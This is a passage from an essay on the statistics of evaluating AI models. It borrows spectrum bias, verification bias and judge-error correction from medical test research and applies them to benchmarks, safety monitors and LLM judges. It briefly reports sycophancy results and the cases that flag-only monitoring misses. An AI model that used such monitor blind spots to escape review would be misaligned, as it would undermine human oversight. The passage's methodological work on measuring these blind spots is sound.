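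Spectrum bias changes the sensitivity and specificity themselves. If harmful messages in real traffic are subtler than the ones in the test, sensitivity might fall from 95% to 60%. The share of alarms that are real would drop only from 4.5% to 2.9%, but the detector would miss 40 of the 100 harmful messages instead of 5. An operator who tracked only false alarms could easily overlook the additional misses.

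Usher-Smith and colleagues give an invented example in which both problems occur together. A family doctor is considering a new test for bacterial infection. In a case-control study of 40 infected patients and 60 people from an orthopedic clinic, the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 97%, so about 96% of positive results are correct. Only 10% of the doctor's own patients with coughs and colds have a bacterial infection, which lowers that figure to 78%. A second study, in the general population, finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. With those numbers, only 50% of positive results among the doctor's patients are correct. A doctor who adjusted for rarity but relied on the first study's sensitivity and specificity would therefore still greatly overestimate how often a positive result is correct.

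### How test prompts differ from real messages

Some of the best data on what people type come from programming. Many developers test coding agents, which are AI systems that edit software on their own, on the SWE-bench family of benchmarks. These use bug reports and feature requests from public software projects, with automatic tests to check whether the agent's changes work. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,229 of these problems with the opening requests from 718 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. In 88% of the real requests, the user stated the problem and added little or nothing else, compared with only 7% of the benchmark problems. Users wrote 87% of the real requests casually, while 94% of the benchmark problems were written formally.

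Medical test prompts are often unusually complete too. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the messages had a median length of 564 words, and the shortest was 357 words. Someone in a mental health crisis may well type much less. The cases in the ChatGPT Health study include exact symptom durations and counts of inhaler uses, and half also include vital signs and laboratory values. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* describes this as a precision no patient produces. It also notes that patients misreport as well as underreport, for example by merging two symptoms or dwelling on something irrelevant.

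Real users also add things that test writers leave out, such as their own wrong guess. In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025), GPT-4o handled missing information fairly well, but its accuracy dropped when the prompt included someone else's confidently worded opinion. Gemini 1.5 Flash was more sensitive to gaps in the patient's history. Both models are old, but the contrast suggests that subtracting a single "realism penalty" from test scores would not work for every model.

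### What happens when prompts become more realistic

Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 of the benchmark problems to match real requests, keeping the underlying task and the automatic tests the same. Across seven models, the average success rate fell by 6.4 points, from about 47% to 40%. The average drop was about 9 points for bug fixes and 4 points for feature requests. The ranking changed slightly, with MiMo V2.5 Pro rising from fourth place to second, though the models it overtook had been ahead by a point or less.

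All of the rewritten requests were sparse, but 12% of the real ones contained more detail. Weighting the two average success rates by the real proportions gives an expected rate of about 41% on these tasks. The estimate covers only the opening request, but a programmer who sees the agent go wrong can reply. It also doesn't account for whether real tasks are easier or harder than the benchmark's.

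Kim and colleagues could add or remove one type of information at a time, which also let them see what the agents had been missing. Describing the correct behavior raised success on bug fixes by 8 points, and explaining why a feature was wanted raised success by up to 7 points. Steps for reproducing a bug, which programmers often ask for, made no measurable difference. Casual wording had only small effects, which varied by model.

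In medicine, wording seems to matter more. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite patients' messages in a more emotional or colloquial tone, then asked five models whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral. On the original messages, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three physicians 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did. On the rewritten messages, agreement fell by 10 points for GPT-4o and almost 16 for Qwen2.5-32B. MedGemma-27B had the lowest score on the original messages but never lost more than 4 points, so the original scores poorly predicted how much each model's score would fall.

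A rewrite can accidentally change the medical content, and a different answer may then be correct. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same after the rewrite. Averaged over all their changes, which also included swapping or removing the patient's gender, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points, Qwen2.5-32B lost 13, and the physicians gained 0.8. The models are therefore somewhat sensitive to wording, though GPT-4o only modestly. One possible reason for the contrast with programming is that a coding agent can look things up in the software itself, while a medical chatbot often has only the message.

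Even neutral rewording can affect a model's accuracy. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), paraphrasing the questions lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 94.4% to 90.5%, so its error rate rose from 5.6% to 9.5%. The test had only 143 questions, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

More natural messages sometimes raise the score. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* reports two experiments on triage with newer models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the first, switching from an exam-style prompt to patient-style messages and free answers raised accuracy from 63.6% to 70.1%. In the second, which used the cases from the ChatGPT Health study, a similar switch with the same facts lowered accuracy from 81.8% to 78.7%. When the models got the patient-style messages but had to answer with a single letter, they scored 84.4%. The natural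 wording apparently helped slightly, and the loss came from the free answers, which are harder to place on a four-point scale.

The experiments suggest that missing information usually does more damage than informal style, although tone can matter a lot for some models. They also show why evaluators should change the prompt and the answer format separately. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, but that is a separate cause that lies in the model, so it would remain even if the mix of cases were right.

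### Conversations

Most benchmarks present the whole task in a single message, while real users often explain what they want over several. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compared the two by giving models the same instructions either all at once or piece by piece from a simulated user. Across six kinds of task, the performance of 15 models fell by an average of 39% when the instructions came in pieces. Models that made a mistake early in the conversation tended not to recover.

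The simulated users were unusually passive, which probably exaggerates the drop. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points out that they did not correct a model's false assumptions, though many real people would. In the same paper, adding a step that rewrites the user's messages to make the intention clearer recovered much of the lost performance. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, instead trained small models to respond to piecemeal instructions as they would to complete ones, which brought them back to between 92% and 100% of their single-message performance. They write that even frontier models still have the gap.

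The clearest safety figures come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which published results in December 2025 on how its models handle conversations about suicide and self-harm. The table shows how often each model responded appropriately.

| | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Conversations of several messages | 56% | 78% | 86% |
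| Real conversations that had already become concerning | 36% | 73% | 91% |

Opus 4.1 is within 1.5 points of its successors on single messages but 30 points behind Opus 4.5 in longer conversations. Someone who saw only the single-message results would have concluded that the older model was nearly as safe. The multi-message test also checks other things, such as whether the model asks clarifying questions, so conversation length may not explain the whole difference. All the tests left out the standing instructions that Claude receives in Anthropic's own app, so users of the app may have had a different experience.

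The single-message test also has a more familiar form of spectrum bias. Anthropic wrote clearly concerning, benign and ambiguous messages. It reports appropriate responses to about 99% of the clearly concerning messages and refusals of fewer than 0.1% of the benign ones, but gives no figure for the ambiguous ones. Clear emergencies and harmless research questions are like the sickest and healthiest patients in a trial of a medical test. Going by Usher-Smith and colleagues' simulation, most of the mistakes should occur on the ambiguous messages, such as indirect expressions of distress.

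### Cases that are harder than real ones

Test cases can also be too hard. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and the prompts they write are far more devious than ordinary requests. A high failure rate on such prompts is a poor guide to how often the model fails ordinary users.

The last row of Anthropic's table comes from a test of this kind. The researchers took real conversations in which an older model had sometimes responded badly, and had the newer model continue them as though the earlier replies were its own. Anthropic warns that this does not measure how likely Claude is to respond well from the start of a conversation. In a similar test for sycophancy, Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in only 10% of the old conversations. Yet when another AI model played the user from the beginning, Opus 4.5 was much less sycophantic than Opus 4.1. The 10% result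 does not mean that Claude flatters users 90% of the time.

Extreme cases still belong in a safety evaluation because some errors do far more harm than others, while overall accuracy counts them all equally. To estimate harm, an evaluator would multiply each kind of case's share of use by its error rate and by the damage a typical error does, then add up the results. A kind of request that makes up one message in a million hardly affects accuracy, but it can account for most of the expected harm if a single failure could kill thousands of people. Red-team results can supply the error rate, but the evaluator still needs to estimate how common such requests are.

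### Where the analogy stops

A conversation changes depending on which chatbot is involved, unlike a blood sample, which stays the same whichever laboratory analyzes it. A chatbot that asks good questions turns partial descriptions into complete ones, as the interviewing versions in Breda and colleagues' study did. Two chatbots with the same users can therefore face different mixes of cases, and no fixed set of messages, however realistic, can represent both. Evaluators who replay real messages from an old model's logs are partly testing the new model on conversations that the old one shaped.

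Spectrum bias also concerns only the messages a model receives, not what people do with its replies. In Bean and colleagues' trial, the first loss occurred when no relevant condition came up in the conversation, and better test prompts could have predicted much of it. The larger loss occurred after the chatbot had named a relevant condition, so even a benchmark made entirely of real users' messages would still have missed it.

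## Verification bias: when only some results are checked

Even when test cases are realistic, checking the results selectively can bias estimates of a test's accuracy. This error is called verification bias, and it arises when a test's result affects whether or how someone checks the case. For example, if patients with a worrying scan have a biopsy and patients with a clear scan go home, nobody finds out how many of the clear scans were wrong. Similarly, if a company's staff read only the conversations that an automatic monitor flags, they don't find out what the monitor missed.

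### Four forms in medicine

In partial verification, only some cases get the reference standard. Pavlou and colleagues give the example of SPECT, a heart scan for detecting narrowed arteries. The reference standard is angiography, an invasive X-ray of the arteries, which doctors order mainly for patients whose scan looks abnormal. Among patients who had both, the scan's sensitivity was 98% and its specificity 13%. After a statistical correction for the patients who never had angiography, sensitivity fell to 65%, meaning the scan missed about a third of cases, and specificity rose to 67%. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a similar correction had a smaller effect, lowering the sensitivity of a needle test for breast cancer from 97% to 86% and barely changing its specificity.

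Differential verification means checking different cases against different reference standards. In a study of lung scans for blood clots, 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Doctors performed angiography on 57 of them and followed the other 74 for a year to see whether a clot appeared. The scans had correctly ruled out a clot in 91% of the 57 patients and 96% of all 131. The investigators thought the true figure was between the two, probably closer to 96%.

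Incorporation bias occurs when a test's result is part of the reference standard used to judge that test. Researchers studied how well X-rays and CT scans reveal a blocked shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. Their reference standard was the neurosurgeons' decision to operate, but the surgeons had looked at those images before deciding.

The fourth problem is that the standard used to judge a test can be wrong, as when the laboratory test for COVID-19 missed early infections. This makes the test being judged look worse than it is if the two make unrelated errors, and better than it is if they tend to make the same mistakes.

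### The Begg and Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes published the usual correction for partial verification in 1983. Suppose a monitor flags 100 of 1,000 conversations. Reviewers read all 100, plus 90 of the other 900:

| | Conversations | Reviewed | Harmful among those reviewed | Estimated harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 90 | 3 | 30 |

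The naive approach counts only the 190 reviewed conversations. Among these, the monitor flagged 60 of the 63 harmful ones, a sensitivity of 95%, and did not flag 87 of the 127 harmless ones, a specificity of 69%. But the reviewers read every flagged conversation and only a tenth of the rest, so each unflagged conversation they read represents ten. That makes 30 harmful conversations and 870 harmless ones that the monitor did not flag. The corrected sensitivity is 60 out of 90, or 67%, and the corrected specificity is 870 out of 910, or 96%.

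The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem, by which

P(flagged | harmful) = P(flagged) × P(harmful | flagged) / P(harmful).

The share of conversations that the monitor flagged, *f*, is known for all of them. The share that is harmful is known only for those that someone reviewed: *h*₁ among the flagged and *h*₀ among the unflagged. Begg and Greenes assume that these shares also hold for the conversations nobody reviewed, which gives

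sensitivity = *f* *h*₁ / [*f* *h*₁ + (1 − *f*) *h*₀]

specificity = (1 − *f*)(1 − *h*₀) / [(1 − *f*)(1 − *h*₀) + *f* (1 − *h*₁)].

Here *f* is 0.1, *h*₁ is 0.6 and *h*₀ is 3/90, so the sensitivity is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.03), or 67%.

The diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity, is 43.5 both before and after the correction because the two errors cancel. This probably explains why two reviews that Pavlou and colleagues cite found that partial verification changed the ratio by a factor of only 1.0 or 1.1. Anyone who measures a monitor's accuracy only by this ratio will miss the problem.

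### When the checked cases are not a fair sample

The correction assumes that within each test result, the checked cases are a fair sample of all cases with that result. Choosing them at random ensures this. If the reviewers instead chose the 90 unflagged conversations because users had complained about them, those 90 would include a disproportionate share of the harmful ones. The remaining 810 might contain only 4 more, and the true sensitivity would then be 60 out of 67, or 90%. If the reviewers instead skipped long conversations, and most of the harm occurred in those, 81 of the 810 might be harmful, and the true sensitivity would be 42%. The formula gives 67% in both cases. Without any assumption about the 810, the data are compatible with any sensitivity from 7% to 95%.

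Medical studies often fail to meet this assumption. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a prostate cancer study in which doctors advised a biopsy for men who tested positive on any of three screening tests. Of the 221 men who tested negative on all three, only one had a biopsy, because separate software had spotted a lesion. One man who wasn't chosen at random is a poor basis for estimating how many cancers the tests missed in the other 220. Day and colleagues repeat the standard advice to check a random share of the people who test negative.

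Even a random sample can be too small. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 40 of 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy. If two biopsies find cancer, the scan's corrected sensitivity is 77%, but if only one does, it is 87%. In a published study of a cervical cancer test, the corrected sensitivity was 100% because the researchers found no missed cases. Finding one would have lowered it to 70%. The heart-scan study is more reliable because it included 32 missed cases, so a few more or fewer would have changed its result very little. In the monitor example, the sensitivity could be anywhere from roughly 40% to 90%, because only three of the 90 conversations were harmful.

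### Selective checking of AI systems

A company that reviews only the conversations its monitor flags can measure what share of them are harmful, but not the monitor's sensitivity, which is the share of all harmful conversations that it flags. If the company calculates sensitivity from the reviewed conversations alone, it will get 100% however many harmful ones the monitor misses, because every harmful conversation it knows about is one the monitor flagged.

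User complaints reveal some misses, but people who don't realize they got bad advice have no reason to complain, as the survey after Bean and colleagues' trial suggests. Whether a case gets checked therefore depends on the kind of harm, and the Begg and Greenes formula cannot correct for that.

Developers also check benchmarks selectively. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of problems in this coding benchmark that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The selection was reasonable because OpenAI wanted to know why progress on the benchmark had slowed. But automatic tests can also accept wrong solutions, and most such errors would be in problems that models appear to solve, which the audit left out. Fixing only the errors it found would raise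 scores. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but its *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too. OpenAI warns that such flaws can distort safety decisions, which rely partly on measured capabilities.

Grading software sometimes leaves out the worst cases. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how models handle human rights, a safety filter blocked one of the language models used as graders from judging many of the bad answers. Dropping those ungraded answers would make the tested models look better than they are.

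Dropping items on which experts disagree has a similar effect. The Chinese safety benchmark in *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) leaves out disputed responses when calculating safe and unsafe rates. Suppose raters agree that 800 of 1,000 responses are safe and 100 are unsafe, and disagree about the other 100. Without the disputed responses, the unsafe rate is 11%, but the true rate could be from 10% to 20%. Medical researchers must also decide how to count unreadable scans. Pavlou and colleagues recommend counting every one as an error to get a deliberately cautious estimate. In a pooled analysis of heart CT studies, this lowered a summary measure of accuracy, on which 1 is perfect, to 0.93, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 under other approaches.

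Evaluators check what the user did next less often than any other result. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge whether each of 48,540 conversations between ten models and simulated users contained behaviors that experts consider good or bad for people. The scores are useful for comparing how models behave, but because the users were simulated, they only predict the models' impact on people.

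Users can also leave most results unchecked. In Breda and colleagues' study, fewer than one in ten users reported a diagnosis. Those who went to a doctor were presumably more likely to have one to report, and the chatbot's own advice may have influenced who went.

### Errors of language-model judges

Experts cannot grade tens of thousands of answers by hand, so evaluators increasingly use a language model as the judge. The judge's verdict then becomes an imperfect reference standard.

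*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compared an automatic grader with human labels on 5,000 decisions about whether a response contained a particular kind of harm. The human labels marked 146 as harmful. The grader missed 76 of these and wrongly flagged 233 harmless ones, so its sensitivity was 48% and its specificity 95%. It was right about 94% of the time, but a grader that called everything harmless would have been right 97% of the time. It also put the rate of harm at 6.1%, about twice the 2.9% in the human labels. Most of the harmful content it missed had an educational or explanatory framing, while many of its false alarms were safe answers that used words associated with harm.

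Judges differ widely in how often they err and in which direction. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested how well 20 models detected harm in conversations between people and AI companions. The models wrongly flagged between 3% and 90% of the harmless conversations, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 23% and GPT-5.4 at 26%. In UDHRBench, several judges missed more violations than they wrongly flagged, by as much as 20 to 1 for Fanar. An evaluator therefore can't correct for these errors with a general rule such as "judges are too strict."

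The same judge can also be stricter than physicians on one task and more lenient on another. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, collected 9,217 scores that physicians had given to medical answers and had language models grade the same answers. On one set of difficult cases, Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average score of 71%, while physicians gave 88%. On emergency-room cases, it gave 82% and physicians gave 78%. On a third set, physicians agreed with each other 67% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with them 68% of the time, GPT-5 30% and Claude 28%.

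For safety, the most worrying pattern is a judge that approves of overconfident answers. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations and tested whether models noticed that something was missing. Four judges credited the models with appropriate caution in 66% to 84% of 50 responses. One independent clinician, who did not know which model had written each response, did so in 52%. The other did so in 70%, so part of the gap depends on which clinician the judges are compared with. The sample was small, and 14 of its 33 distinct messages were still answerable after the cut.

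Automatic graders did better in some other comparisons. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), an automatic grader matched the majority of three physicians on 94.5% of 1,296 judgments, while individual physicians matched their colleagues on 92.3%. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of judges tended to be stricter than clinicians. The panel's clinical safety scores were within one point of the clinicians' scores 79% of the time, the lowest rate among the six qualities graded. A well-designed judge can therefore do about as well as a doctor on some tasks, but the evaluator has to establish this for each task. High overall agreement isn't enough when harm is rare, since the grader with 94% accuracy had a sensitivity of only 48%.

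A judge may also share the blind spots of the model it grades. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, warns that automated grading can stop being an independent check, a problem that resembles incorporation bias. The judge in ImpactBench, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models tested, and it came second to another GPT-5.6 model. Those two may have been the best, but the design cannot rule out favoritism. Evidence on whether judges favor related models is mixed. Afrasyab found that judges gave higher ratings to models from their own company, while Buckley and colleagues found no systematic preference.

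### Correcting a judge's score

If evaluators know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can correct the rate it reports. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

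For the grader that reported 6.1% harm, this gives (0.0606 + 0.9520 − 1) / (0.4795 + 0.9520 − 1), or 2.9%. The formula also shows how judges' errors can make differences between models look smaller. If a second model's true rate of harm were 1%, the same grader would report 5.2%. The two reported rates would differ by less than a percentage point, even though the first model's true rate would be almost three times the second's.

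The Rogan and Gladen formula assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, so evaluators can keep using old human labels when harm becomes more or less common. Begg and Greenes instead assume that reviewed and unreviewed cases with the same verdict are equally likely to be harmful, so evaluators need a new random sample whenever the traffic changes. Spectrum bias is a reason to doubt the first assumption, since a judge may miss one model's mistakes more often than another's.

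*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting a judge's scores can make a comparison between models less accurate. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity put Gemma 33 points behind, because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. A method that used separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead as about 14 points. Fiedler advises evaluators to measure the judge's accuracy separately for each model and to make weaker claims when it is low or differs between models.

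Human labels for this purpose cost money. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, evaluators need about 200 labeled answers to get a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points. Sometimes it is better to skip the judge and estimate the rate from the human labels alone. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity is worth using only if the true rate is between about 6% and 94%, and many harms are rarer than 6%.

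### Random audits and blinded review

The most direct remedy for partial verification is to have reviewers read a random sample of the unflagged cases. The number of reviews needed depends on how rare the missed cases are. If one unflagged conversation in a thousand is harmful, reviewers will find one on average in a sample of 1,000, and more than a third of such samples will contain none. To estimate the rate to within roughly a third either way, they need to find about 30, which takes about 30,000 reviews, or 1,000 hours at two minutes each.

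Reviewers can save effort by sampling suspicious conversations more heavily, as long as they record each conversation's chance of being selected and weight the results accordingly. Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008) demonstrated this in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, using data from 1,295 patients who might have had a blood clot in the leg. They kept everyone with a clot and a random sample of the others, then weighted the sample to represent the whole group. With this weighting, 30% of positive tests were correct, the same as in the full data.

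The saving has a limit. Suppose a second model picks the most suspicious 50,000 of a million unflagged conversations, and these contain 800 of the 1,000 harmful ones. Reading 2,000 of the 50,000 would turn up about 32. But reading 2,000 of the other 950,000 and finding no harmful ones would not rule out about 1,400 missed cases there. The audit needs a large sample of the conversations that look harmless, because a monitor's unknown weaknesses would be among them.

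Reviewers should also not know what the monitor or judge decided. Pavlou and colleagues warn that a positive test can make doctors search the reference images more carefully for disease. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a person labeled 185 responses without seeing the judge's labels. Their agreement on which responses were unsafe was 0.86, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample deliberately included extra unsafe responses. This makes finding errors more efficient, but the error rates need reweighting before they apply to all responses. Measuring how much people disagree also takes more than one reviewer. In ImpactBench, pairs of experts who judged the same conversations agreed only 44% to 73% of the time, depending on the behavior. Using two reviewers and a third to settle disagreements at least doubles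 the cost, and for medical answers the reviewers have to be clinicians.

### Following up users, and the limits of privacy

Reviewing conversations cannot show whether a user called an ambulance, so someone has to contact the user later or consult other records to find out. The length of follow-up also matters. Pavlou and colleagues cite a review of scans for early multiple sclerosis in which studies with shorter follow-up tended to overestimate sensitivity and underestimate specificity.

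Researchers will lose contact with some people. In a study of scans for appendicitis, researchers could not establish whether 63 of 589 patients had the condition. They calculated accuracy once as though all 63 had it and once as though none did, which gives a range that reflects the uncertainty. This works well when about a tenth of cases are missing.

Privacy seriously limits both audits and follow-up. Auditors who read 30,000 unflagged conversations to find 30 harmful ones also read 29,970 harmless ones, some about illness or marriage trouble. Following up outcomes intrudes more, because it requires linking a conversation to a person and perhaps to a medical record. Privacy can also rule out sending text to another company's model. Buckley and colleagues could not send case notes from real emergency patients, so they left those cases out when they tested whether judges favor their own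 answers.

They also trained a smaller judge that a hospital can run on its own computers. With 93 physician-scored answers to two cases, its agreement with physicians on the hardest task rose from 46% to 61%. A local judge keeps records inside the hospital, but someone still has to read a sample of them to check the judge.

Asking users for permission to review their conversations respects their privacy but can reintroduce the bias. People who have discussed suicide or a crime may be especially likely to refuse. Suppose half of a random sample agrees to a review and 3% of their conversations are harmful. If the rate among those who refuse is between half and three times as high, the overall rate is between about 2% and 6%. If we assume nothing about those who refuse, the overall rate could be from 1.5% to 51.5%.

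## What people do with a model's advice

Testing a model on realistic cases and checking its answers properly may still not show how well people would do with it. That also depends on reliance, meaning how far people follow the model's advice when it is right and when it is wrong. The members of the public in Bean and colleagues' trial could hardly tell good suggestions from bad ones. Doctors know far more about medicine, but in experiments they also often misjudge a model's advice.

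### A formula for assisted accuracy

On a task with one right answer, a person who consults a model can end up right in two ways. Either the model gives the right answer and the person accepts it, or the model gives a wrong answer and the person rejects it and then works out the right one. So

assisted accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *r* × *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the model is right, *a* is the chance that the person accepts right advice, *r* is the chance that they reject wrong advice, and *c* is the chance that they answer correctly after rejecting it. Rejecting right advice adds nothing, because any other answer is wrong.

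Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and people accept 60% of its right advice and reject 50% of its wrong advice. When they reject wrong advice, they answer correctly 40% of the time. Accepting right advice then gives them correct answers in 54% of cases, and rejecting wrong advice adds 2%, so people with the model are right 56% of the time. A new model that is right 95% of the time would raise that to 58%, and even a perfect model would raise it only to 60%. If the developer instead kept the old model and got people to accept 80% of its right advice, they would be right 74% of the time.

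These figures are based on the assumption that improving a model doesn't change how people rely on it. People may trust a more accurate model more, which would add to the gain, but they may also check it less.

Encouraging people to trust the model more can raise their acceptance of right advice, but they will probably accept more wrong advice too. If acceptance of right advice rises to 80% but rejection of wrong advice falls from 50% to 25%, assisted accuracy is still 73% because the model is usually right. But people now follow wrong advice in 7.5% of all cases instead of 5%. If some of those errors are dangerous, the extra accuracy may not be worth it.

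The person improves on the model only if the errors they fix, (1 − *p*) × *r* × *c*, outnumber the right answers they reject, *p* × (1 − *a*). In the original example, they fix 2 errors and reject 36 right answers in every 100 cases. To break even, they would have to accept almost 98% of the model's right advice.

### Doctors with GPT-4

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 US doctors to work with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and had an hour for up to six cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training. For each case, the doctors proposed three diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and suggested next steps. Graders scored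 the answers without knowing which group they came from.

Participants' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same cases.

Those numbers may overstate how much good advice the doctors ignored. The researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds, while the doctors wrote theirs on the spot. The scoring also gave credit for each relevant finding entered on a form. A model can fill in the form completely in seconds, but a doctor who spends nine minutes on a case may leave out something they noticed. On the final diagnosis alone, the doctors with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of being at least partly right, compared with those without it. The confidence interval ran from 0.9 to 4.0, which is compatible with no benefit or a large one. Sánchez (2026),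 in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on doctors' reasoning, points out that the trial did not measure why the model's advantage disappeared when doctors used it.

GPT-4 did help doctors in a similar trial at the same three institutions, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*. The 92 doctors answered questions about what to do for a patient, which often have no clear right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored between six and seven points higher. The first trial's confidence interval includes a benefit of that size, so the two results may not conflict.

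Researchers have since tried to raise *a* and *r*, instead of *p*, by improving how doctors use the model. *From Tool to Teammate* tested a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on the diagnosis, and *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* enrolled 60 doctors who already had AI training. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reviews recent work and suggests that training and collaborative workflows may help more than access alone. Its own experiment, in which an AI made suggestions during a simulated consultation, also found signs of overreliance.

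### Why radiologists did not benefit from a better AI

A much larger experiment shows in more detail how people misuse good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They randomly varied whether a radiologist saw an AI's estimate of how likely each abnormality was, and whether the radiologist saw the patient's clinical history. The reference standard was the average of five chest specialists' opinions.

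The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The best possible combination of its estimates and a radiologist's own would have been more accurate than 86% of them. When the radiologists could see the AI's estimates, their own moved about 18% closer to them but on average became no more accurate. The clinical history, which the AI was not given, reduced the radiologists' error by 4%.

In the average, gains in some cases cancel out losses in others. Seeing the AI's estimate helped radiologists when it put the chance of an abnormality very low, and hurt them when the estimate was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who were already confident.

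Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight relative to their own, which would lose some of the benefit but could not by itself make the AI harmful. They also treated the AI's estimates as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. Suppose half of patients have a disease, and a radiologist and an AI each see a shadow and put the chance of disease at 70%. If the two estimates were independent evidence, the combined chance would be about 84%. If both rest on the same shadow, the chance is still 70%, and a radiologist who raises the estimate to 84% is counting the shadow twice.

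Prejudice against AI is an unlikely explanation. The radiologists had seen 50 examples of the AI's output before they started, and in a survey afterwards only 16% thought it was inaccurate. But the AI dates from 2019 and accuracy was measured against expert opinion, so the size of the AI's lead may not carry over to other systems.

### What a hundred experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues expressed the differences in standard deviations so that they could average results from different scales.

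| Comparison | Difference (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI vs. people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI vs. the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better with AI help on average, but the two together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The last row is the most relevant to strong models. When the AI was better than people, letting people make the final decision generally reduced accuracy.

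One set of experiments in the review used the same design for different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When the task was to identify birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. By the formula, people in the bird task must have accepted at least 86% of the AI's right advice and corrected at least 63% of its errors. People in the hotel task could have scored 69% without judging the advice at all, by following a random 91% of it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

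Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no detectable difference on average, but the type of task mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together performed 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination performed 0.19 standard deviations better, though that gain could be due to chance.

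The results varied widely between experiments, so the averages poorly predict how any particular system will perform. The review also covers studies only up to mid-2023, which is too early to include most research on chatbots, and it leaves out tasks that people or AI cannot do alone.

### When the advice is wrong

A good model makes few mistakes, so average accuracy shows little about how people handle them. Some researchers therefore insert mistakes on purpose. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

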